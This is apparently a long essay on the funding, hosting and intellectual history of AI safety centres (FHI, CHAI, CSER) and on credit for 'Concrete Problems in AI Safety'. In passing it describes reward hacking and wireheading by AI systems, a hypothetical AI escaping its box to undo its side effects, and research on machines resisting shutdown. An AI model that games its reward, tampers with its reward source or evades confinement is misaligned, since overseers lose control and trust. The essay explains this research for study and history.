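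The original method has two drawbacks for building a helpful machine. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but people who want to be understood often demonstrate on purpose. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, addressed both problems in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

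They described a game with two players, a person and a machine. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the person takes an action *a*ᴴ, and the machine takes an action *a*ᴿ. Both players then receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both players try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The machine has a reason to learn what the person wants because its reward depends on it, and the person has a reason to teach the machine because its later actions will affect the person's reward.

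The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the machine considers every value equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the machine can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the machine would make two paperclips. The machine would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it as the average, 0.75, and make 90 paperclips. Those are actually worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. A person who takes the machine into account does better by making one of each. This is worth 0.04 less at first, but it shows the machine that the preference is weak. The machine then makes 50 of each, for a total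 of 51. Making one of each is better whenever 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both below 51, which means for θ between about 0.446 and 0.554. So the best way to teach the machine in this game sometimes differs from what would be best for someone acting alone.

The team also showed that the two players' joint problem reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. Computer scientists already knew how to state such problems and solve small cases. The team later used the framework to study when a machine would let a person switch it off.

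The model assumes that the person knows θ and plans well. Real people are inconsistent, and there are billions of them with different wishes. Open Philanthropy expected CHAI's topics to include human inconsistency and trade-offs among people, so both sides knew of these gaps at the start. Seven years later, Russell's report still listed learning from "imperfect human instructions" among the centre's subjects, under the newer name of assistance games.

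CHAI did not originate the idea, because the paper came out before the centre had done any work. The work was academic by employer, venue and training, but at least some of its funding was philanthropic. Russell said at the launch that the Future of Life Institute had funded the research behind his group's "surprising new ideas". The mathematics comes from computer science and goes back to 2000. Part of the motivation came from outside the field, since Russell's statement also borrowed Bostrom's phrase "the essential task of our age" to describe the problem. The two men's circles had already met in 2013, when, Sandberg records, Russell gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy of AI hosted by FHI.

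Russell still defends the approach. In *TI pioneer*, an autumn 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, he proposed AI systems that are never completely certain of their objective and that, when they lack knowledge, consider the interests of all humanity rather than those of a single user.

### Cambridge's two centres

CSER began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, an entrepreneur who had co-founded Skype. They approached Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had published a book on whether civilisation would survive the century. At a panel for CSER's tenth anniversary, Tallinn recalled that the three had different purposes (CSER, 2021). One wanted a centre with strong links to the British government, another wanted to raise the subject's profile, and the third wanted a place for "hardcore" academic research. Tallinn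 thought that existential risk research in 2011 lacked money, talent and reputation. He could supply some of the money, and he credited part of the later gain in reputation to Cambridge's name appearing beside the words "existential risk".

Oxford's centre, FHI, helped to set up Cambridge's, CSER, by lending it an experienced administrator. The founders announced CSER in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Price then approached FHI about applying for grants together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the FHI administrator who later criticised FHI's dealings with Oxford, became CSER's acting manager in 2013. Tallinn's first donation bought out part of his time and allowed FHI to hire part-time cover. Ó hÉigeartaigh later became CSER's executive director.

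In January 2013 the two centres made their first joint bid, asking a public funder, the European Research Council, to support a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Its leaders would be Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid got through two rounds, and the organisers expected to hire a full team in spring 2014 if it won. According to CSER's *About us*, the centre's first postdocs did not start until September 2015, which suggests that the bid lost.

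The founders had hoped to combine research-council money with donations, but it is unclear how far they succeeded. CSER's general description of itself doesn't break down its income. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, credits Tallinn's donation with setting up the centre. CSER's own appeal page, *Support us*, tells potential donors that none of its work would be possible without them. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, reports that CSER had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, by June 2022. Appeals for gifts naturally stress gifts, so these pages show that donors matter to CSER but not what share of its income they provide.

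CSER has never belonged to a single-subject department. It began in Cambridge's interdisciplinary Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Since 2023 it has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which combines those fields with the natural, medical and technical sciences. Dasgupta chaired its management committee at the time of the anniversary. The centre says it has a full-time team of fourteen working on biological, environmental and AI risks, about a third of the size FHI reached.

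Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the centre's first postdocs, feared that scientists would dismiss it as hype or a vanity project. She remembered magazine articles about "supermen saving the world" appearing in her first week. By 2021 Ó hÉigeartaigh could point to five papers published in Nature-group journals within a few months, and to another paper with more than 500 citations.

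The Leverhulme Trust promised £10 million over ten years to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER helped to launch in 2016. Cambridge leads the centre, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Russell's $1.5 million from the Trust, also over ten years, is very probably Berkeley's share. Like Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, the Trust is a private philanthropic funder, but British academics in every discipline routinely apply to it, so its grants look much more conventional to a researcher's colleagues. The centre also could not be closed by a single faculty, because each partner university employs its own people.

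### Posts, degrees and hosts

The table compares FHI as it was before the hiring freeze with the two surviving centres.

| | FHI | CHAI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Berkeley AI Research Lab, in computer science | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity; earlier, an interdisciplinary humanities centre |
| Permanent posts | Rare; researchers usually had contracts of two or three years | Professors hold them in their own departments | Senior academics among the founders held chairs; most researchers are research associates |
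| Who awards degrees | Oxford; FHI's grants paid for some graduate students | Berkeley, through its ordinary doctoral programmes | Cambridge |
| When a grant ends | Contracts lapse unless there is new money and the faculty agrees to renew | Professors stay; postdocs, support staff and student funding are at risk | Most research posts need new money |

All three universities keep the power to award degrees, but their centres differ in how closely they are tied to teaching. Professors at Berkeley's CHAI supervise doctoral students as part of their normal work, so each student who graduates gives the department a reason to value the centre. Researchers at Oxford's FHI didn't have to teach, which gave them more time to think but also meant that the Faculty of Philosophy could lose them without having to find anyone to take their classes.

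The centres group differently when compared by permanent posts, and CSER is closer to FHI than to CHAI. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy keeps a list of CSER's members, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. In August 2026 it consisted largely of managers, research associates and senior research associates. At Cambridge those research grades usually go with fixed-term, grant-funded jobs. One member, Charlotte Hammer, is Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience, a sign that the university has begun to make regular academic appointments in the centre's subject. At the anniversary panel, CSER was still asking how many of its researchers wanted to be professors and how many preferred to work in government or for nonprofits.

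### Did these differences close FHI?

Oxford was able to end FHI so completely because FHI relied on short contracts, though it did not close for lack of a grant. If Berkeley abolished CHAI, Russell and his colleagues would still have their laboratories and students, and much of the research would continue under another name. Short contracts don't explain why the faculty wanted to close FHI, however, since CSER relies on similar contracts and Cambridge has kept it open.

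Bostrom's explanation, that centre and host were a poor match, is better. Computer scientists at Berkeley can judge a paper on reward learning by the standards they apply to one another. CSER's hosts exist to house people from different disciplines. FHI needed philosophers to approve its mathematicians and biosecurity researchers. The Global Priorities Institute's survival in the same faculty suggests that philosophers can house a donor-funded centre whose research they recognise.

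The founders' standing may also have mattered. Russell had chaired the department that his centre depended on, and CSER had Rees, Price and Dasgupta to speak for it inside Cambridge, whereas FHI turned to its main donor to lobby Oxford. The centres' conduct may have played a part too, since Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run CSER, criticised FHI's. With more patient management, an institute of FHI's design might have survived, or might only have lasted a few years longer.

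CSER has survived with donor money and fixed-term staff, so these do not by themselves doom a centre. But FHI differed from the two survivors in its host, its founders' standing and perhaps its conduct, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. The cases are also not independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at two of the centres, and Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired as an AI safety researcher in 2012, later investigated grants to CHAI for Open Philanthropy. Age complicates the comparison too, because FHI lasted about fifteen years before the freeze, longer than either CHAI or CSER has existed.

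### The centres in late 2026

CHAI was still operating in autumn 2026, when Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* described Russell as its director. In September its website listed ten faculty members, at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. The list is a poor guide to who is active, since one entry still describes a professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. The five-year grant of January 2021 should have run out around January 2026, and there is no clear public record of a renewal. CHAI may have other donors or unspent money. If it has neither, the loss of funding will affect postdocs and support staff long before it affects the professors.

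The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was also open in September 2026. It was inviting gifts by card or direct debit and directing larger donors to the university's head of development for arts and humanities. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre both belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year commitment dates from 2016, so it ends at about the same time as CHAI's largest grant. It is not publicly clear what will replace the Trust's funding.

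## Does philanthropic funding make a university centre less academic?

Critics of donor-funded centres argue that donors can shape research without asking for a particular result. Defenders answer that every funder does this, and that universities have depended on gifts for centuries. If a centre is judged by who funds it, philanthropic money makes it less academic by definition. The dispute is therefore about whether donors' money changes what a centre studies, whom it hires and what it publishes.

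### How a donor can influence research

Donors can most easily influence a centre's choice of topics. In its 2018 award to FHI, Open Philanthropy reserved large sums for biosecurity and AI governance, which gave the institute good reason to expand in those areas. Donors can also affect who works at a centre by funding some posts and not others. When a grant comes up for renewal, staff whose contracts end with it have the most to lose if the donor is disappointed, so they may hold back work they expect the donor to dislike. This kind of influence is the hardest to study because researchers can't count papers that were never written.

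Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) examined how such influences work across a whole field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in a *First Monday* special issue on ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power. They asked how people in AI safety build and maintain their epistemic culture, the shared habits and values by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They traced its main ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and analysed four kinds of activity: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

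They concluded that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and keeps up with safety papers on the community's forums. The community informs each of these decisions. If this picture is right, donors influence research more by paying for the clubs, advice and prizes through which people become researchers than by instructing professors.

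The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, put large sums into such activities in 2022. The fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and her colleagues found the community "still going strong" despite losing such a large donor.

The study is better evidence that the AI safety community exists than that donors distort the community's findings. It set out to describe AI safety in depth and deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, largely aside. Without a comparison, readers can't tell how unusual AI safety is. Chemists also recruit students through mentors and summer schools and compete for prizes on questions that someone else has set. When a reader shared the article's introduction on LessWrong, the few replies were mostly about its long paragraphs, though one person also complained that they couldn't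 find the main point.

### A critique from inside FHI and CSER

Carla Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp was at CSER when they wrote the best-known criticism of their own field, *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that research on existential risk had grown up around a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermism gives overriding weight to the far future.

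The approach affects what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that, by this definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress. They thought few people would agree. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

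They argued that the field's funders tend to find this approach congenial. They cited Tallinn's role in founding CSER, Elon Musk's seat on its advisory board and his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, and a $25 million AI safety programme funded by Vitalik Buterin, another technology billionaire. They also noted that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written a series of essays that strongly echoed the approach. In their view, a small and unrepresentative group therefore had too much say over research that concerns everyone.

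Cremer and Kemp saw the effects in the field's priorities. Researchers often ranked AI above climate change, for which there is much more data, because nobody could rule out a speculative story in which AI kills everyone. Researchers who considered AI the greatest danger still tended to recommend more work on safe AI over halting its development, although they were more willing to support bans in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspected that this was because AI, unlike risky experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future.

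The overlap between donors' views and the centre's ideas doesn't show that the donors produced the ideas. Bostrom's founding papers are older than FHI and much older than Open Philanthropy's grants to it. Donors more likely found a view they already liked and paid for it to grow. That is still influence, because a rival view without rich supporters would have stayed small. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of two of Bostrom's papers and 24 of a paper proposing an alternative framework. They called the comparison imperfect, and the alternative was only three years old.

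Their conclusion proposes four reforms, none of which concerns how centres should raise money. They wanted researchers to separate the science of extinction from its ethics, state their assumptions, learn from other fields that study risk, and involve a wider range of people, with citizens' assemblies to judge the policies researchers recommend.

### How people responded

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an article for the news site Vox, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had hoped to make room for alternative approaches, and that some people urged them not to publish the paper for fear of losing donations. According to *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, several senior figures tried to stop the paper. The post quotes Cremer and Kemp as saying they lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it.

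This account comes from the two researchers, partly at second hand. If it is accurate, the pressure came from people who were worried about what donors might do, which can happen without a donor threatening anyone. But the paper still came out with both centres' names on it, and in the acknowledgements the researchers thank almost two dozen reviewers for their suggestions. They were able to criticise their centres' donors by name, though perhaps with consequences that would deter others.

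Some effective altruists were sympathetic. In a forum discussion of *How effective altruists ignored risk*, one reader thought the article contained "a few more potshots" than it first seemed to, but found a lot to learn from it. The reader was upset that people had been afraid to voice their doubts openly and had contacted Cremer instead.

The sharpest disagreement was over who should control the money. Cremer had proposed structural reforms to make decisions in effective altruism less centralised. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023), in which she and Kemp were interviewed, links to a forum post that opposes some of these proposals, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. The title's point is fair for a movement, whose members have no claim on a donor's fortune. It is less persuasive for a university centre, because a university can refuse a gift or insist that its own academics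 decide how to spend it.

### Other funders steer research too

Donors can also free researchers to follow their own interests, as FHI's staff suggested when they complained that academic grants pulled them away from their main questions. A public agency that funds only certain topics influences research much as a donor does. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded some of the work in Stuart Russell's Berkeley laboratory, and few people would call the laboratory less academic as a result.

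Companies influence research as well. In the introduction to the special issue that carried Ahmed's article, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf wrote that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Hendrix (2024) quotes the passage in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, which introduces a podcast about the special issue. Burrell and Metcalf were criticising the AI industry, but their point also gives reason to doubt that a computer scientist without a philanthropic grant is free of wealthy people's influence.

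Public and private money are often hard to separate. The US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds much of the country's university science, runs a network of AI research institutes with partners that include the Simons Foundation, the Department of Defense, the chipmaker Intel and the bank Capital One, according to a notice from the University of Southern California. A professor at one of these institutes may therefore be spending a bank's money under what colleagues regard as an ordinary government grant.

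These comparisons show that philanthropic money isn't uniquely corrupting, but not that it is harmless, since a field with several compromised funders is no more independent than a field with one. The better argument for philanthropic money is that researchers who can choose among funders with different aims depend less on each one.

### Private money and public review

NSF and Open Philanthropy have tried an arrangement in which a donor pays and a public agency chooses the projects. In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of systems that rely on machine learning. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), carries the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers looking for ways to guarantee that such systems are safe.

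NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the money went to eleven projects, which works out at just under $1 million each. Open Philanthropy's grant could have covered at most 46% of the $10.9 million, and probably covered less, because the programme had a second deadline in January 2024.

The grant-listing website GrantEngine reproduces the summary of one jointly funded project, which tests safety methods on small self-driving cars and in a simulator. The summary mentions the partnership with Open Philanthropy and states that NSF judged the proposal by its usual criteria of intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society).

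The donor could therefore influence the topic by helping to pay for a programme on machine-learning safety, while the agency applied the same standards as it does to other research. To the universities, the funding looked much like any other public grant. This is good evidence that private money can pass through an academic selection process. It is weaker evidence about FHI or CHAI, where Open Philanthropy judged the centres itself and funded them directly.

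Public review probably also affects which work gets support. The funded projects include one on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the full range of rewards an action might bring, including rare bad outcomes, rather than only the average. Such projects are closer to the engineering research that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed than to Bostrom's work. A proposal to study whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off might have seemed too speculative to the same reviewers. This gives donors who want to support unusual questions a reason to avoid this arrangement, and critics of those questions a reason to prefer it.

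### What studies of drug research have measured

The best measurements of how funders affect results come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with studies that had other sponsors.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that a product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83), though that figure is based on only six papers.

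Standard checks for poor methods could not explain the difference. A trial can follow its plan and still favour the sponsor if, say, the plan compares a new drug with a weak alternative. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes in carrying out the trial may miss this.

The review concerns companies that make the drugs and devices under study, so its figure of 27% doesn't apply to philanthropic funding of AI safety. A manufacturer earns more if its drug appears to work, whereas Open Philanthropy doesn't sell a product whose sales depend on what a CHAI paper concludes. A closer parallel would be an AI company that pays for research into whether its own systems are safe.

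But donors can have other reasons to prefer some conclusions. A foundation that has spent years funding work on AI risk might not welcome a finding that the risk is negligible, and a centre that reported one would weaken the case for its own next grant. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to look for a similar bias in AI safety, and to doubt that ordinary peer review would catch it. Nobody appears to have compared AI safety papers by funder in the same way. Doing so would be difficult because a drug trial usually tests whether a product works, while a paper on existential risk often has no such measurable result.

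### Academic, independent or correct

Whether work is academic, whether it is independent and whether it is correct are separate questions, though people who argue about donors often treat them as one. Academic status depends on the five criteria of employer, funder, venue, training and control. Independence depends on whether the researchers could have reached an unwelcome conclusion without losing their jobs or their next grant. Correctness depends on the evidence and reasoning. For example, university doctors run many company-sponsored drug trials and publish them in medical journals. These trials are academic by employer and venue but not independent, and most of their results may still be correct.

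*Democratising Risk*, whose authors held university posts, criticised the people who funded their field. That is good evidence of their independence, but it doesn't make the paper's claims true. The claim that donors' views helped to set the field's priorities, for example, needs support from the history of grants and ideas.

A lack of independence matters less when other people can easily check the work. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had philanthropic support, but any reader can check the arithmetic of its office-supplies game. A donor's preferences can't change the answer, though they may have influenced whether anyone worked on the problem. By contrast, Cremer and Kemp objected that it is unclear how anyone could judge the accuracy of Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. Readers have to rely more on the judgement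 of the person making such an estimate, so they have more reason to ask who paid for the work and who else might have.

Job security also affects independence. A donor has less influence over CHAI's tenured professors than it had over FHI's researchers on short contracts, so two centres with the same donor can differ greatly in how independent they are.

### How concentrated the money is

Researchers are also less independent when few other funders would support them. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it was for work on existential risk. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, appears to have since given more than that in about two years; Ford reported a figure of $205 million in Transformer. NSF announced $10.9 million, about a twentieth as much, and some of that came from Open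 Philanthropy.

These figures show that Coefficient Giving spends a great deal, but they don't give its share of the field's money, which depends on what counts as part of the field. That share is probably very large if the field includes only research done outside the companies and aimed at catastrophic risk, but it would be much smaller if the field also included company safety teams, government institutes and the neighbouring university research that Leech wanted to count.

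A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can still apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust or a public agency. How much this protects the researcher depends on how much those funders' views differ. According to *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, grantmakers in effective altruism have very similar backgrounds and opinions, and few deep critiques get funded. If that is true, a researcher with an unpopular idea could apply to several of these grantmakers and be turned down by each.

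## Who should be credited for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"?

In June 2016, six researchers from two universities, a company and a nonprofit released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems they thought machine-learning researchers could start work on at once. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Navaie's history and *Mind the Gap!* both say the paper helped turn general worries about AI into a technical agenda. But its five problems have very different origins, and its authors' affiliations support several answers about who deserves the credit.

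The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain the problems. Two of them arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. The first is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way, because nothing in its goal refers to the vase. The second is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them.

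Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a machine when good judgements are hard to get. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people don't want it to ask about every object, so it has to learn what they want from a few answers.

The other two problems can occur even when the goal is right. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without doing something disastrous. The robot should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift means that conditions differ from those in training. A robot that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap.

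### Dividing the credit among the authors

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, a research team at Google; Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford; Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley; and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Amodei and Olah come first, with a note that they contributed equally.

If only the lead authors count, Google gets all the credit. Many people described the paper this way when it came out. OpenAI's own announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), said that Google Brain researchers had led the work. Krakovna's *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016) named only Google in its title, though it mentioned the other institutions in its first sentence.

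Counting each institution once gives the universities half the credit, since they are two of the four. Fractional counting divides the credit equally among the authors and adds up the shares by institution. Google gets 50% for its three authors, the two universities together get 33%, and OpenAI gets 17%.

According to the acknowledgements, Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and did a minority of his work at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research, a nonprofit that hosts researchers. If that minority is a fraction *f* of his work, Berkeley gets (1 − *f*)/6 of the credit. Stanford gets Steinhardt's full sixth, so the universities' share is (2 − *f*)/6. Since *f* is between 0 and one half, that share is between 25% and 33%.

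| Rule | Google | Stanford and Berkeley | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authors only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each institution once | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Equal shares, by printed affiliation | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Equal shares, adjusted for Christiano's other work | 50% | 25–33% | 17–25%, including Theiss Research |

The adjustment changes the universities' share by at most eight percentage points, while the choice of rule changes it from zero to 50%. Each rule also has an obvious flaw. Counting each institution once gives OpenAI, which had one author, as much credit as Google, which had three. Fractional counting treats Mané's contribution as equal to Amodei's, though the paper's equal-contribution note covers only Amodei and Olah.

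Printed affiliations can also mislead. OpenAI's announcement, credited to Christiano and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, says that "we", along with researchers from Berkeley and Stanford, are co-authors of the paper. Christiano was the only Berkeley author, so the announcement counts him both in OpenAI's "we" and among the researchers from Berkeley.

Affiliations soon changed too. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the end of August 2016. Filan (2021) said on his podcast about AI risk research that Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017. By then three of the six authors worked there, so a count by current employer would have tripled OpenAI's share within about eighteen months.

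The universities' contribution came entirely from doctoral students. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI growth*, a profile of Christiano's research, describes him as a PhD student in computer science at Berkeley, and Steinhardt had called himself a PhD student the year before. No professor was an author, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, had not yet opened. Christiano's work was academic by employer, but a philanthropic funder supported it. The paper was a preprint, so it was not academic by venue, and half its authors reported to managers at Google. They thanked the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish.

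### Where the problems came from

None of these counting rules shows who thought of the problems. University researchers were already studying safe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues called arguably the most studied of the five, citing two existing surveys. Earlier researchers had tried training machines to avoid the worst outcomes rather than to do well on average. Others had used human demonstrations or simulators, or confined a machine to situations it could recover from. A drone high above the ground, for instance, can experiment fairly freely because there is time to rescue it.

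Distributional shift has an even older literature, in statistics and economics as well as machine learning. One standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. If *p*₀(*x*) is how common an input *x* was in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it will be in use, each example gets the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose 10% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser have an unfamiliar accent, but 50% of its users do. Each accented recording then gets a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1), and each of the others gets about 0.56 (0.5/0.9).

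The method assumes that each input has the same correct answer in both settings. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can test this assumption without labelled examples from the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning. Their contribution here was mainly to explain existing methods, compare them and ask how they would work with modern neural networks.

Reward hacking has more varied sources. From economics, the paper borrows Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, because cleaning well normally takes a lot of it, the robot can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Engineers had already seen such behaviour. Researchers who used simulated evolution to design a circuit that kept time got a radio instead, which picked up the regular signals of a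 nearby computer.

The paper also covers wireheading, in which a machine tampers with the source of its reward. It cites Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, and Daniel Dewey, whose 2014 paper it attributes to Oxford's FHI. Another citation is to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a thought experiment in which a machine can distort its own perceptions. Much of this work was theoretical, and Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments.

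Scalable oversight came largely from Paul Christiano, a coauthor. In a footnote, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that its main discussion of the topic "draws heavily on an informal essay" on his blog. He proposed training a machine that is shown its true reward only some of the time. For example, it might learn to play a video game from a few reports of its real score by discovering that the number on the screen usually predicts that score. Roboticists had already studied how machines could learn a reward from human feedback, and Amodei and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on this. Christiano developed his proposal as a university student, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute that he acknowledged in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and published it outside academia.

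*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also credited Steinhardt's essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), saying that informal posts by him and Christiano had inspired parts of the paper. Steinhardt argued in the essay that AI needed at least the care that engineers give to bridges, and probably extra precautions in the long run. One of his examples was a program for recognising names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a superficially similar dataset. He also discussed Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and wrote that MIRI had proposed perhaps the earliest research programme on the subject. Commenters on his draft included Stanford professor Percy Liang, Nate Soares of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

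Counting references understates the outsiders' contribution to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Only twelve of the paper's 170 references, about 7%, are works by Bostrom or Yudkowsky, works that the paper attributes to FHI or MIRI, or the forum post on side effects by Stuart Armstrong of FHI. But reference lists tend to be longest on topics where earlier researchers have published most. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they concentrated on reviewing earlier work for safe exploration and distributional shift, and were more exploratory about side effects and reward hacking, which had received less attention. Academic sources therefore dominate the parts of the paper that propose the least.

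### Low-impact agents

Of the paper's problems, avoiding side effects owes the most to LessWrong, though university researchers raised a version of it first. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington asked computer scientists to find ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm humans. They suggested telling planning software which conditions it must not disturb and which it must restore when it finishes. Amodei and colleagues listed Weld and Etzioni's paper among earlier calls for work on safety and noted that it was mainly about classical planning, in which a program reasons from a given description of the world instead of learning from experience.

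For the more general problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), a LessWrong post about how to build an AI that changes the world very little. Armstrong already worked at FHI, which had published his technical report *Utility indifference* two years earlier (Armstrong, 2010), so the post had an academically employed author but did not appear in an academic venue. Armstrong opens the post by thanking Christiano for his help, and Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems" four years later.

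Armstrong imagined a "master" AI that writes the code for a second AI, the "disciple", and sends it down a wire. A random event occasionally erases the code on the way. The master can compare the future in which the code arrives (*X* = 1) with the one in which it is lost (*X* = 0). It tries to achieve a modest goal, such as making up to a thousand paperclips, but incurs a penalty for any difference between the two futures. The random event gives a fairly precise meaning to "what would have happened without the disciple".

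Comparing the futures in every detail doesn't work, because the disciple's presence already makes them different. Armstrong suggested grouping similar worlds together by measurements such as each country's GDP, the volume of sewage in each city and the price of circus tickets. For each group of worlds *W*, the master finds the difference between its probability in the two futures, and the penalty is the sum of these differences:

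Σ |*P*(*W* given *X* = 1) − *P*(*W* given *X* = 0)|

Suppose the only measurement is whether next year's GDP will be normal, and the chance of this without the disciple is 90%. A disciple that quietly makes a thousand paperclips leaves the chance at 90%, so the penalty is zero. One that seizes factories and lowers the chance to 10% incurs a penalty of 0.8 for the normal worlds and 0.8 for the others, a total of 1.6. Since paperclips beyond the first thousand add no reward, the master has no reason to accept that penalty.

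In the comments, a reader whom others call Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, described how the scheme could fail badly. An AI answers a question, and the answer makes somebody sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself to restore the world to what it would have been. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that one sneeze would barely change the probability it assigns to a hurricane. This is a good answer as long as the AI can't predict the weather that far ahead, but people wanted such a scheme mainly for machines that could predict far more than humans can.

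Amodei and colleagues moved the idea into reinforcement learning. They first considered penalising the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state, but a robot with that penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes made by other people. They then suggested comparing the future under the robot's plan with the future if it stood still. This closely resembles Armstrong's comparison, with standing still in place of the erased code. One difficulty is that a robot may do harm if it suddenly stands still while carrying a heavy box.

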